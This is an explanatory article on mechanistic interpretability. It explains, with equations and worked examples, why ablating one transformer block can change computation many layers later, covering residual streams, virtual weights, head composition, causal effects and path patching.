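# Why removing one transformer block changes computation many layers later

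## What does a transformer block add, and what does it mean to remove it?

A transformer is a neural network that passes a list of vectors through a long stack of blocks and turns the result into a prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes it as the dominant architecture behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each block adds to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them, so much later blocks can still use an early block's output.

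In ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a transformer with something uninformative and compares the result with a normal run. When that part is a block, the largest changes sometimes appear many layers later.

### From a token to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, if a text ends in "Barack", "Obama" is a likely continuation.

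The model first looks up each input token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists 2026 models with vocabularies from about 65,000 to about 262,000 tokens. The vector for "Barack" has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Older models also add a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Newer ones mostly encode position inside the attention blocks, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

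This vector is the starting value of the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Every token position has its own stream, which is a running total and does no computing itself. Researchers say a block "reads" from the stream when it takes the current total as input, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

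Attention blocks move information between positions. An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For the position of "Barack", each head computes a weight for that position and for every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. They come from comparing a "query" vector, computed from the stream at "Barack", with a "key" vector computed from the stream at each candidate position. The head then takes a weighted average of further vectors, the "values", and maps the average back to the width of the stream:

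    output of head at position i = sum over j ≤ i of A(i,j) · x_j · W_V · W_O

Here x_j is the head's input at position j, A(i,j) is the attention weight, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. A(i,j) depends on the query and key weights, and the information the head copies from position j depends on W_V and W_O. Programmers usually implement the heads by joining their results end to end and multiplying once by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to the stream, so researchers can remove a single head as well as a whole attention block.

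An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that widens it, typically to four times its original width. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In a common interpretation, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), a neuron's input weights detect a pattern, and its output weights are a vector that the block adds in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. According to Barez and colleagues, MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge. Many 2026 models replace the single MLP with a "mixture of experts", in which a router picks a few small MLPs from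 a large set for each token, but the block still adds one vector to the stream.

Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream, while the running total itself stays unnormalised. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which has largely replaced it, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Under RMSNorm, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13) before learned scaling. The block therefore receives the direction of the stream but hardly any information about its length.

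After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

If every block were removed from the model, the embedding of "Barack" would go straight to the unembedding, and the prediction could depend only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues find that this direct path still contributes to predictions in full models by helping to represent pairs, such as "Barack" and "Obama", that more general grammatical rules do not cover. The rest of the prediction comes from what the blocks add.

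### The equations of a layer

One attention block followed by one MLP block makes up a layer, and GPT-3 has 96 of them. Usage varies. Some papers call the two parts "sublayers" and reserve "block" for the pair; here a block is always a single attention or MLP unit. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the computation of layer l as follows, with h_l for the residual stream that enters the layer:

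    a_l = Attention(Norm(h_l))
    m_l = MLP(Norm(h_l + a_l))
    h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

The h_l term in the last line is the skip connection, which carries the stream past the blocks unchanged. A layer's contribution is its output minus its input, h_(l+1) − h_l, which equals a_l + m_l. The attention block contributes a_l, and the MLP block contributes m_l.

Applying the last line again and again, from the embedding h_0 to the final state h_L, gives

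    h_L = h_0 + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + ... + (a_(L−1) + m_(L−1))

Every contribution enters this sum with a weight of exactly one, whatever its depth. But the terms are not independent. For example, the model computes m_7 from a stream that already contains a_3, so a change in a_3 can alter m_7. Removing a_3 from a running model can therefore change later terms as well, whereas deleting it from the sum on paper leaves them fixed.

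Suppose the residual stream has only three entries and arrives at a layer as (2, 0, 1). The attention block adds (0, 1, 0), the MLP block then adds (−1, 0, 0), and the stream leaves as (1, 1, 1). If the attention block's output is replaced with zeros and the MLP block still adds (−1, 0, 0), the stream leaves as (1, 0, 1), which lacks only the vector that attention would have added. But the MLP block's output may depend on the second entry, which attention had set to 1. With that entry at 0, the MLP block may add nothing, and the stream then leaves as (2, 0, 1). In that case, removing the attention block also changes the first entry from 1 to 2, even though attention had added 0 to it.

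Some models run the two blocks of a layer side by side, with the MLP block reading h_l instead of h_l + a_l. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an open model of that name, gives the formula

    h_(l+1) = h_l + Attention(Norm_1(h_l)) + MLP(Norm_2(h_l))

and explains the choice mainly by efficiency; an earlier codebase had gained 15% in throughput from it, with comparable training loss in the early stages. (The two separate normalisations were a coding oversight. The developers noticed it too late to restart, and small-scale tests showed no difference in performance.) *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) describes the same arrangement in Google's PaLM, with one shared normalisation, and Raschka lists models that Cohere released in 2026 with attention and experts in parallel. For ablation the arrangement has a simple consequence: the MLP block cannot react to the loss of the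 attention block in its own layer, so the earliest possible reaction comes one layer later.

Other recent designs depart further from the equations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, say that residual connections with normalisation before each block are standard in modern language models, but object that they add up all layer outputs with fixed weights of one. Their alternative, which the Kimi K3 models use, learns the weights, as Raschka explains in *attention residuals*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with several parallel residual streams, which a learned matrix mixes between blocks. There, h_(l+1) − h_l includes the changes made by mixing as well as what the blocks added. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. The Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues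 study have a single stream, and the standard equations describe them exactly.

### What removing a block means

To ablate a block, a researcher replaces its output during a single run of a trained model. The simplest method sets the output to zero. For an attention block, this means setting a_l to zero, so the stream passes that point unchanged and the MLP block reads Norm(h_l). To skip a whole layer s, Csordás and colleagues set h_(s+1) equal to the stream that entered the layer, which removes both a_s and m_s. Other replacements, such as the block's average output over many texts, can give different results. None of these methods changes the weights, so the next run is normal unless the researcher intervenes again.

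To measure the effect of removing a block, a researcher runs the model on the same text twice, once intact and once without the block. The researcher records the residual stream after every layer in both runs and subtracts one set of values from the other. The text and weights are identical, so any difference beyond hardware rounding must come from the removal. The researcher can also compare the final probabilities or the output of any later block.

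Pruning looks similar but has another purpose. An engineer who prunes a model deletes parts for good, to make it smaller or faster, and often trains the remainder afterwards to repair the damage. If the retrained model performs well, then the remaining weights were able to learn to manage without the deleted part. That leaves open whether the original model was using it. Ablation without retraining speaks to the original model, because every remaining weight is still the one that training produced with the block in place. (Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for training a new model without some design feature, which is a different experiment again.)

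Researchers ablate parts of a network because inspecting its internal numbers gives only correlations. A head may attend to the subject of a sentence every time and still have no effect on the prediction. Peng and colleagues compare ablation to knockout experiments in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene, observe what function the organism loses, and then try to restore that function by putting the gene back. In their own experiments, ablation revealed a difference that a standard measure of similarity did not. They trained a model of 781 million parameters with four parallel residual streams and found streams with very similar contents by that measure. Then they zeroed two streams at a time and restored one. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid on average 82% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%.

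An ablation can show that a block made a difference on certain texts, but it doesn't show what the block computes. Because later blocks run on the altered stream, the change at the output combines the absence of the block's own vector with whatever the later blocks did differently as a result.

### The puzzle

Suppose a researcher zeroes one attention block in layer 5 and compares each later block's output with its output in the intact run. The outputs are almost the same in layers 6 to 19, but one block in layer 20 produces something quite different, and the prediction changes with it. The researcher then restores the first block and zeroes the attention block in layer 6 instead. This time, almost nothing changes in the later blocks or the prediction.

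Csordás and colleagues mapped which layers of Llama 3.1 70B build directly on which earlier ones, and found that the interacting layers were not necessarily close together. Measurements on real models differ from what one would expect on an assembly line, where leaving out a part at station 5 should cause trouble at station 6, and an omission by any worker should cause some trouble.

The earlier work they review is also divided. Some studies found models robust to skipping any layer except the first and last ones, and one group deleted half of a model's layers without much loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, though the model got worse at mathematics. Other studies traced elaborate mechanisms that span several layers and ought to fail when one part is missing.

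## How does one block's output reach blocks many layers later?

Each block's input is a sum that includes the output of every earlier block. The output of an attention block in layer 5 can therefore affect a block in layer 20 without passing through any of the fourteen layers in between.

### The sum that a later block reads

The sum for the final residual stream also holds at any earlier depth. For the vector that enters layer l, the terms end at layer l − 1:

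    h_l = h_0 + (a_0 + m_0) + (a_1 + m_1) + ... + (a_(l−1) + m_(l−1))

The input to the MLP block of layer l has one more term, a_l. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the input to its last MLP block is a sum of 192 vectors: the embedding, 190 contributions from the first 95 layers, and the output of the attention block just before it. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) derives the same kind of sum for image networks.

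A block's first step after normalisation is linear: it multiplies the stream by a matrix of input weights, W_I. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term separately and adding up. For a block that reads the stream entering layer 20, this means

    W_I h_20 = W_I h_0 + W_I a_0 + W_I m_0 + ... + W_I a_5 + ... + W_I m_19

If a researcher zeroes the attention block in layer 5, the term W_I a_5 disappears from the equation. The other terms stay the same unless the removal also changes the output of a block in between. a_5 appears in the equation in the same way as a_19, regardless of distance.

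Normalisation complicates this a little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can fold mean subtraction and the learned scale and shift into the neighbouring weights, which leaves only division by a number computed from the whole stream. At any one position, all terms share that divisor, so the result is still a sum of the same terms, each scaled equally. But the stream tends to grow with depth, and the divisor grows with it. Chen and colleagues argue that this growth dilutes each layer's contribution, so an early vector makes up a shrinking share of later blocks' input.

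A block's nonlinear steps mix the terms, so its output doesn't split into one part per earlier block. An MLP neuron applies its function to the whole sum, and an attention head uses a softmax to turn its scores into weights. The block's response to a_5 can therefore depend on every other term.

### Virtual weights

Blocks write linearly as well: an MLP block multiplies its neurons' activations, z, by a matrix of output weights, W_O. When a later block multiplies that contribution by its own input weights, the result is

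    W_I (W_O z) = (W_I W_O) z

Elhage and colleagues call the product W_I W_O "virtual weights". The earlier block's neurons feed into the later block as if these weights connected the two directly. The product contains no matrix from the layers in between.

The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the vector that the earlier neuron writes and the later neuron's input weights. Suppose an active neuron writes (0, 2). A later neuron with input weights (0, 1) receives 2 from it, and one with input weights (1, 0) receives 0, however many layers separate them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) counts about 620 million pairs of earlier and later neurons even in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019.

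Virtual weights are also more meaningful than the individual entries of the stream. If we rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave the same. The 300th entry of the stream would then hold something else, but W_I W_O would not change.

### Subspaces and bandwidth

A stream with hundreds or thousands of dimensions can carry many signals at once. A single attention head writes to a small subspace of it, often with 64 or 128 dimensions. If a later block's input weights map that subspace to zero, the virtual weights between the head and that block are zero, and removing the head leaves the block's input unchanged apart from normalisation.

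A block in layer 5 may write to a subspace that the blocks in layers 6 to 19 hardly read but a block in layer 20 reads strongly. The vector it writes stays there unless another block adds its negative. This is one way that removing the layer 5 block could change the computation in layer 20 while barely affecting the layers in between.

The channels that carry a block's output to later layers can be very narrow. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines signals between attention heads in different layers of GPT-2. Head 0 of layer 3 affects head 9 of layer 7, which affects head 9 of layer 9. These signals occupied subspaces of only one or two dimensions.

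Across the whole model, however, there are too few dimensions for every neuron to have its own direction. Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a 50-layer model with the usual four neurons per dimension in each MLP block, the neurons before layer 25 outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, as do the neurons after it. Models can still represent more things than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. But a block reading one direction then also picks up a little of the others that overlap with it.

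### Queries, keys and values

An attention head reads the stream through three matrices, one each for queries, keys and values, so an earlier head's output can affect it in three ways. Take the text "The cat sat" and a later head working at the position of "sat":

- **Query composition:** the earlier head's output at "sat" changes the query, and so which positions the later head attends to.
- **Key composition:** the earlier head's output at "cat" changes the key there, and so how well "cat" matches the query.
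- **Value composition:** the earlier head's output at "cat" changes what the later head copies from "cat".

The algebra for queries and keys is short. Before scaling and softmax, the attention score between positions i and j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK combines the query and key weights. Wang splits the stream at each position into the earlier head's output, w, and everything else, r:

    (r_i + w_i)ᵀ W_QK (r_j + w_j) = r_iᵀ W_QK r_j  +  r_iᵀ W_QK w_j  +  w_iᵀ W_QK r_j  +  w_iᵀ W_QK w_j

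The term with w_j alone is key composition, and the term with w_i alone is query composition. Removing the earlier head deletes every term that contains a w. The attention weights sum to one, so a lower score for "cat" also means more weight on "The" and "sat". The later head may then copy quite different information, even if the earlier head wrote a small vector.

Value composition chains two movements of information together without changing the attention pattern. If one head copies from the previous token and a later head does the same, the pair copies from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a "virtual attention head". In the small two-layer models they studied, these pairs mattered little. Key composition mattered most, because it produces induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

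### A worked example

A stream with two coordinates, (a, b), is enough to show that removing a block can leave the next block's computation unchanged but change the computation of the block after it. The stream starts at (1, 0), there is no normalisation, and the model's output is the final value of a.

| | Intact | Without block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Block 1 adds (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
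| Block 2 adds (a, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Block 3 adds (3 × max(b − 1, 0), 0) | (5, 2) | (2, 0) |

Removing block 1 lowers the output from 5 to 2, although block 1 never writes to a. The drop comes from block 3, which reads b and whose contribution to a falls from 3 to 0. Block 2 reads only a, so it contributes (1, 0) in both runs, and inspecting it alone would miss the effect of the removal.

Without block 2, the output is 4, because b is still 2 and block 3 still adds 3. Without block 3, the output is 2. Removing blocks 1, 2 and 3 one at a time therefore lowers the output by 3, 1 and 3. These drops add up to 7, although the blocks together raise a by only 4. The 3 that block 3 adds depends on both block 1 and block 3, so the total counts it twice.

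Without skip connections, each block's output replaces the state. Block 1 turns (1, 0) into (0, 2). Block 2 reads a = 0 and outputs (0, 0), which overwrites the 2 that block 1 wrote to b. Block 3 then reads b = 0 and also outputs (0, 0). Removing block 1 no longer changes the final output. For the 2 to reach block 3, block 2 would have to copy it by outputting (a, b), which here is (0, 2). Block 3 would then output (3, 0).

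In a deep network without skip connections, every block between the one that writes a vector and a distant one that reads it would have to copy the vector forward. This is possible in principle. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to set a transformer's weights by hand so that an MLP returns its input unchanged. If the neurons compute max(x, 0), one way to copy a coordinate takes two of them, since x = max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0). An MLP of the usual width, four neurons per dimension, would then use half its neurons for copying. The paper also shows that a block with a skip connection can replace its input x with f(x) by adding f(x) − x. Both designs can therefore preserve or overwrite a vector, but a block with a skip connection needs weights to cancel the old vector, while a block without one needs weights to keep it.

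Some recent models have several parallel streams, and an early block's contribution passes through every mixing matrix between it and a distant block. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that in a model with 27 billion parameters, unrestricted mixing could amplify signals about 3,000-fold in the worst case. To prevent this, it allows only matrices with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one, a restriction *DeepSeek-V4* also adopts. A product of such matrices has the same property, so mixing preserves the average across the streams through any number of layers.

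In the full version of attention residuals, each block has its own learned weights for the embedding and all earlier outputs, so an early output can count heavily for one later block and hardly at all for an adjacent one (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, attention residuals add about 4% overhead to training Kimi K3 and 2% to running it.

### Which distant connections training builds

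A skip connection offers every later block the same sum. Which terms a block responds to depends on its weights, and those come from training. Wang measured this for whole models by comparing what each component writes with what each later component reads. For a writer's output matrix W and a reader's input matrix R, the measure is

    C = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer can write. It is 1 if each of them uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. For randomly oriented matrices, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so chance corresponds to a C of roughly 0.036.

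Before training, composition between heads was at chance level, with only 2–3% of pairs more than two standard deviations above chance and about as many equally far below. The skip connections were all in place, but no later head read preferentially from any particular earlier head. In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, 61–84% of pairs were well above chance for query and key composition within the first thousand steps. Pairs well below chance appeared only between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Training first aligned many heads with one another and then also moved some apart, so that they interfered less than random heads would.

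Many of the connections that stood out in the trained GPT-2 small were long. Wang selected 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head connections, and the median distance between the writing and reading heads was five layers, against four for all possible pairs. The selection compared each pair with others at the same distance, so this does not mean that distant heads couple more strongly in absolute terms. Heads in the first layer were coupled below chance to heads in the next seven layers, but strongly to heads in the last two layers and to the unembedding. This suggests that removing a first-layer head could leave much of the middle of the network unaffected and change computation near the end.

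To test whether heads grouped together by the weight-based measure formed a working mechanism, Wang froze the outputs of thirty such heads at average values. This reduced the model's ability to copy repeated sequences of random tokens by 94.7%. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer reduced it by a median of 1.9%. The result is good evidence for the group but much weaker evidence for any single connection within it. Wang describes the map as one of "potential connectivity, not traffic".

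In models with several residual streams, too, training determines how the model uses the paths that the architecture provides. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) analyses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The design allows broad mixing between streams, but the trained model mostly passes each stream on with little mixing, and its blocks read from and write to the streams selectively.

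### Interference weights

A large virtual weight may also be a side effect of storing more facts than there are dimensions. For example, three directions in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart, and two unit vectors at that angle have a dot product of −0.5. If a model stores three unrelated facts along these directions, a neuron that reads one fact will receive −0.5 whenever another is present. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such weights "interference weights". These weights connect meaningful components but don't improve predictions, and may make them worse.

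The researchers trained small networks to pass 100 features, meaning separate properties of the input, through a stream of 20 dimensions. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but 20 dimensions are too few for that, so the trained networks also had many connections between different features (interference weights). When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were positive again, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. In a more realistic version, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate them.

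In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same thing in a transformer trained on real text. Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional stream, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

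One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model must predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. To test whether such weights matter, the researchers measured how far the output probabilities move when a weight is removed (its "effectiveness") and how much the average prediction error, or loss, rises (its "helpfulness"). The weight to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push that logit down, and the little effect it had was harmful.

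Across the model, a virtual weight's size did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. Deleting the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. Deleting the smallest weights instead did far more damage. Large weights can also cancel one another. For a feature that is active on newlines, the largest weights came from the token's position, but a second path through attention carried almost exactly the opposite signal, so the two summed to a nearly constant value. In other cases, the largest weights are helpful, as their size suggests. For example, the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text linked it to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful.

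A one-layer model cannot show how common interference is between distant layers. But deep models also have too many signals for the width of the stream, which causes interference, and many more blocks share that stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, Anthropic researchers had earlier found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but had not tested for it. If two features are never active on the same text, the virtual weight between them has no effect, however large it is.

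Even a useful connection has no effect on some inputs. Suppose block 1 in the worked example adds (0, 0.5) instead of (0, 2). Block 3 is unchanged and still reads b, but b − 1 is now negative, so block 3 adds nothing and the output is 2 with or without block 1. A researcher has to run the model on a given text and intervene to find out whether a later block depends on an earlier one for that text.

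## By which routes does the effect of a removal travel?

Removing a block changes the output both because the block's own vector is missing and because later blocks respond differently. Causal inference has separate terms for these two contributions.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely, so its total effect combines the two influences. Finding the direct effect would require comparing women who take the pill with women who don't, while holding pregnancy fixed.

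McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply the same terms to a transformer by treating its computation graph as a causal graph. Each block's output is a variable, with an arrow to everything that reads it. The notation do(Z = z′) means that someone sets the variable Z to z′, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Let Z be the output of the block to be removed, M the outputs of all later blocks, and Y the quantity of interest, such as a logit. In the intact run, Z has the value z and M has the values m. After the removal, Z is z′ (zero, in the simplest case) and the later blocks respond with the values m′. Then, for a given text:

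    total effect    = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y
    direct effect   = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y
    indirect effect = Y(do(Z = z, M = m′)) − Y

To measure the direct effect, a researcher removes the block but forces every later block to output what it did in the intact run. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the block but forces every later block to output what it would have if the block had been removed. These measurements are much easier in a transformer than in medicine, where they would require observing the same patient both with and without treatment, because a researcher can rerun the transformer on the same text and read or set any value.

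In the three-block example from the previous section, removing block 1 had a total effect of −3 on the output. The direct effect was 0, because block 1 never writes to the output coordinate, and the indirect effect was −3.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect whenever Y is a sum of the blocks' contributions, even if the blocks are nonlinear. Otherwise, they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and a treatment that works only with aspirin. Treatment without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin without treatment also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the total effect is that the patient recovers. A neuron in a later block can combine its inputs in a similar way.

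A block's output at one token position can directly affect only the prediction made at that position. It can affect a prediction at another position only if at least one later attention head carries the information there. McGrath and colleagues measured direct and total effects in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. Removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, which means these layers mattered because of what later layers did with their output.

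### From one change to many paths

How a small change spreads through later layers follows from the equations of a layer. Let h_l be the residual stream entering layer l, at all token positions together, and let F_l(h_l) be what the layer adds. If a removal has changed the stream by δ_l, the layer now adds F_l(h_l + δ_l). For a small change, this differs from the original contribution by about J_l δ_l. The matrix J_l is the layer's Jacobian, which lists how much each number in the contribution changes per unit of change in each number of the input. The skip connection also passes δ_l on unchanged, so

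    δ_(l+1) ≈ δ_l + J_l δ_l = (I + J_l) δ_l

where I is the identity matrix. If the researcher skips layer s, whose contribution was c, the change starts as −c. At the end of the network it is

    δ_L ≈ −(I + J_(L−1)) · ... · (I + J_(s+2)) · (I + J_(s+1)) · c

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes such matrices for trained Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, with 1,000 samples for each of 32 layers. In the Llama and OLMo models, each matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. The calculation gives each layer only one token, so the matrices leave out any effect of shifting attention between tokens.

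Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over paths. For two later layers, A and B:

    (I + J_B)(I + J_A) = I + J_A + J_B + J_B J_A

Each term is one route the change can take to the end: around both layers, through A only, through B only, or through A and then B. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) groups the terms of the same expansion, for any number of layers, into the identity, the single Jacobians, and all products of two or more Jacobians.

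Every additional layer doubles the number of paths. If layer 5 is skipped, the change can take 2^14 = 16,384 paths through the 14 layers before layer 20. One path skips all 14 layers, 14 enter exactly one, and 91 enter exactly two. Without skip connections, the identity matrices disappear, leaving only the path that enters every layer. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) proves the equivalent result for the gradients that flow backward during training. A five-layer network with connections between every pair of layers has eight paths from layer 5 back to layer 1, compared with one in a plain network.

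Suppose the removed block contributed a single number, 1, and two blocks follow. Block A adds 0.5 times its input to the stream, and block B adds −0.4 times its input.

| Path | Calculation | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Skips A and B | −1 | −1 |
| Enters A only | −1 × 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Enters B only | −1 × (−0.4) | +0.4 |
| Enters A, then B | −1 × 0.5 × (−0.4) | +0.2 |
| All paths | −1 × 1.5 × 0.6 | −0.9 |

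The direct effect is −1 and the indirect effect is +0.1. Block B's contribution changes by +0.6, of which +0.4 comes straight from the removed block and +0.2 comes through block A. Someone who recorded only block B's output would see the +0.6 but not this split.

How much each path carries depends on how strongly the blocks respond to their input. If every block's response were r times as strong as the signal on the skip connection, a path through k blocks would carry a weight of r^k, so halving r would cut the weight of a four-block path to a sixteenth. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measured this in networks of 48 MLP blocks and found that short paths, which mostly follow skip connections, carried most of the magnitude. In networks that normalise each block's input, r also falls with depth as the residual stream grows. Everett's networks were untrained and had no attention, so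 short paths may not dominate as much in a trained language model.

Attention moves information between tokens, so a path through attention also runs from token to token. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the terms with one Jacobian as single hops from one token to another, and the terms with two as hops through a third token. The paper estimates that if attention is spread fairly evenly, the strength of two-hop paths is about √(head width / residual stream width) times its theoretical maximum. For GPT-2 small, that is √(64/768), or about 0.29. The estimate may be too low for the many heads that attend sharply to one or two tokens.

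### Normalisation as a further route

A removal can affect a later block even if that block ignores everything the removed block wrote. Suppose the stream is the sum of two vectors at right angles, of lengths 3 and 4. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If normalisation divides the stream by its length, a later block reads the longer vector as 4/5 = 0.8. Without the vector of length 3, the stream has length 4, and the block reads the same longer vector as 4/4 = 1. (RMSNorm multiplies both readings by the same constant, which makes no difference here.)

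Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that normalisation lets each component affect almost every later one in this way. The individual effects are often small. If a stream is the sum of 100 vectors of equal length, all at right angles, removing one shortens the stream and raises the readings of the others by about 0.5%. But the change affects every later component that reads the stream at that position. Removing a vector that points against the rest of the stream instead lengthens the stream, so later blocks receive everything else at a smaller scale.

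Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out what this does to a logit when no later block can respond, as with a head in the last layer of a model that runs attention and MLP in parallel. Let S be the final normalisation's divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the removal. The new logit is S/S′ times the sum of the old logit and the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor. Subtracting the old logit gives

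    change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The remaining 14.5 is rescaled to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, a simple case of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda checked the direction of the rescaling for one head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zeroing the head shrank the divisor on all of those tokens.

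### Direct logit attribution

If we keep the divisor fixed at its value from the intact run, the logits become a sum with one term per block. Direct logit attribution uses this to estimate a block's direct effect without removing anything. It takes the block's contribution c from the intact run, applies the final normalisation with the recorded divisor σ, and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U:

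    attribution of c = (c / σ) · G · W_U

G is the learned scale of the normalisation. With LayerNorm, the researcher first subtracts the mean of c's entries. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a block's score for "Obama" is 2, its vector adds 2 to the "Obama" logit.

The fixed divisor leaves out the rescaling, which can have a large effect. In the example with lengths 3 and 4, suppose a token's logit reads only the longer vector. The shorter vector's attribution to that token is 0, yet removing it raises the logit from 0.8 to 1. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap between them was 49% of the direct effect's average size. After they fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of the divisor, the gap fell to zero and the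 model's loss rose only slightly.

Such errors may still leave the ranking of components unchanged. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared this kind of attribution with measured direct effects for the most important neurons of one late MLP block, and found that the two led to the same conclusions and differed mainly in magnitude. A more serious limitation is that the method measures only direct effects, so an early layer can score close to zero and still be essential to the prediction, as in the measurements by McGrath and colleagues.

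### Isolating a route

Restoring the whole residual stream to its original value partway through the network doesn't show which path an effect takes, because it blocks every path at once. In a standard transformer, everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through the stream, taken over all token positions. In the example with blocks A and B, the stream between them has changed by −1.5. Restoring its original value undoes the effect along all four paths, whatever the gains of the two blocks.

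In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Gemma model with four methods for making its behaviour more consistent across differently worded prompts, then blocked the resulting shift in the residual stream. Blocking it at any one of the middle layers they tried removed essentially the whole effect of all four methods. This confirms that layers pass information to one another through the stream, but it doesn't show which layers contain the mechanism.

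Path patching changes what one chosen reader receives without changing what the other readers receive. In the two-block example, if the rest of the stream is zero, block B's input in the intact run is 1.5, with 1 from the block under study and 0.5 from block A. Removing only the 1 changes block B's output from −0.6 to −0.2, a change of +0.4. Removing only block A's 0.5 changes it from −0.6 to −0.4, a change of +0.2. These two changes add up to the 0.6.

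*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the method to study how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. To measure the route from one attention head (the sender) to a later one (the receiver), the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original text and on an altered text, and record the output of every head.
2. Run the original text again, with the sender's output taken from the altered text and every other head frozen at its original output. Record what the receiver would now get as its query, key or value.
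3. Run the original text once more, change only that input to the receiver, and let the rest of the model respond.

The difference in the prediction measures the effect that travels from sender to receiver without passing through any other head. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the paper calls this the sender's direct effect on the logits. But step 2 does not freeze the MLP blocks, so this "direct effect" includes routes through them, which are indirect under the stricter definition above.

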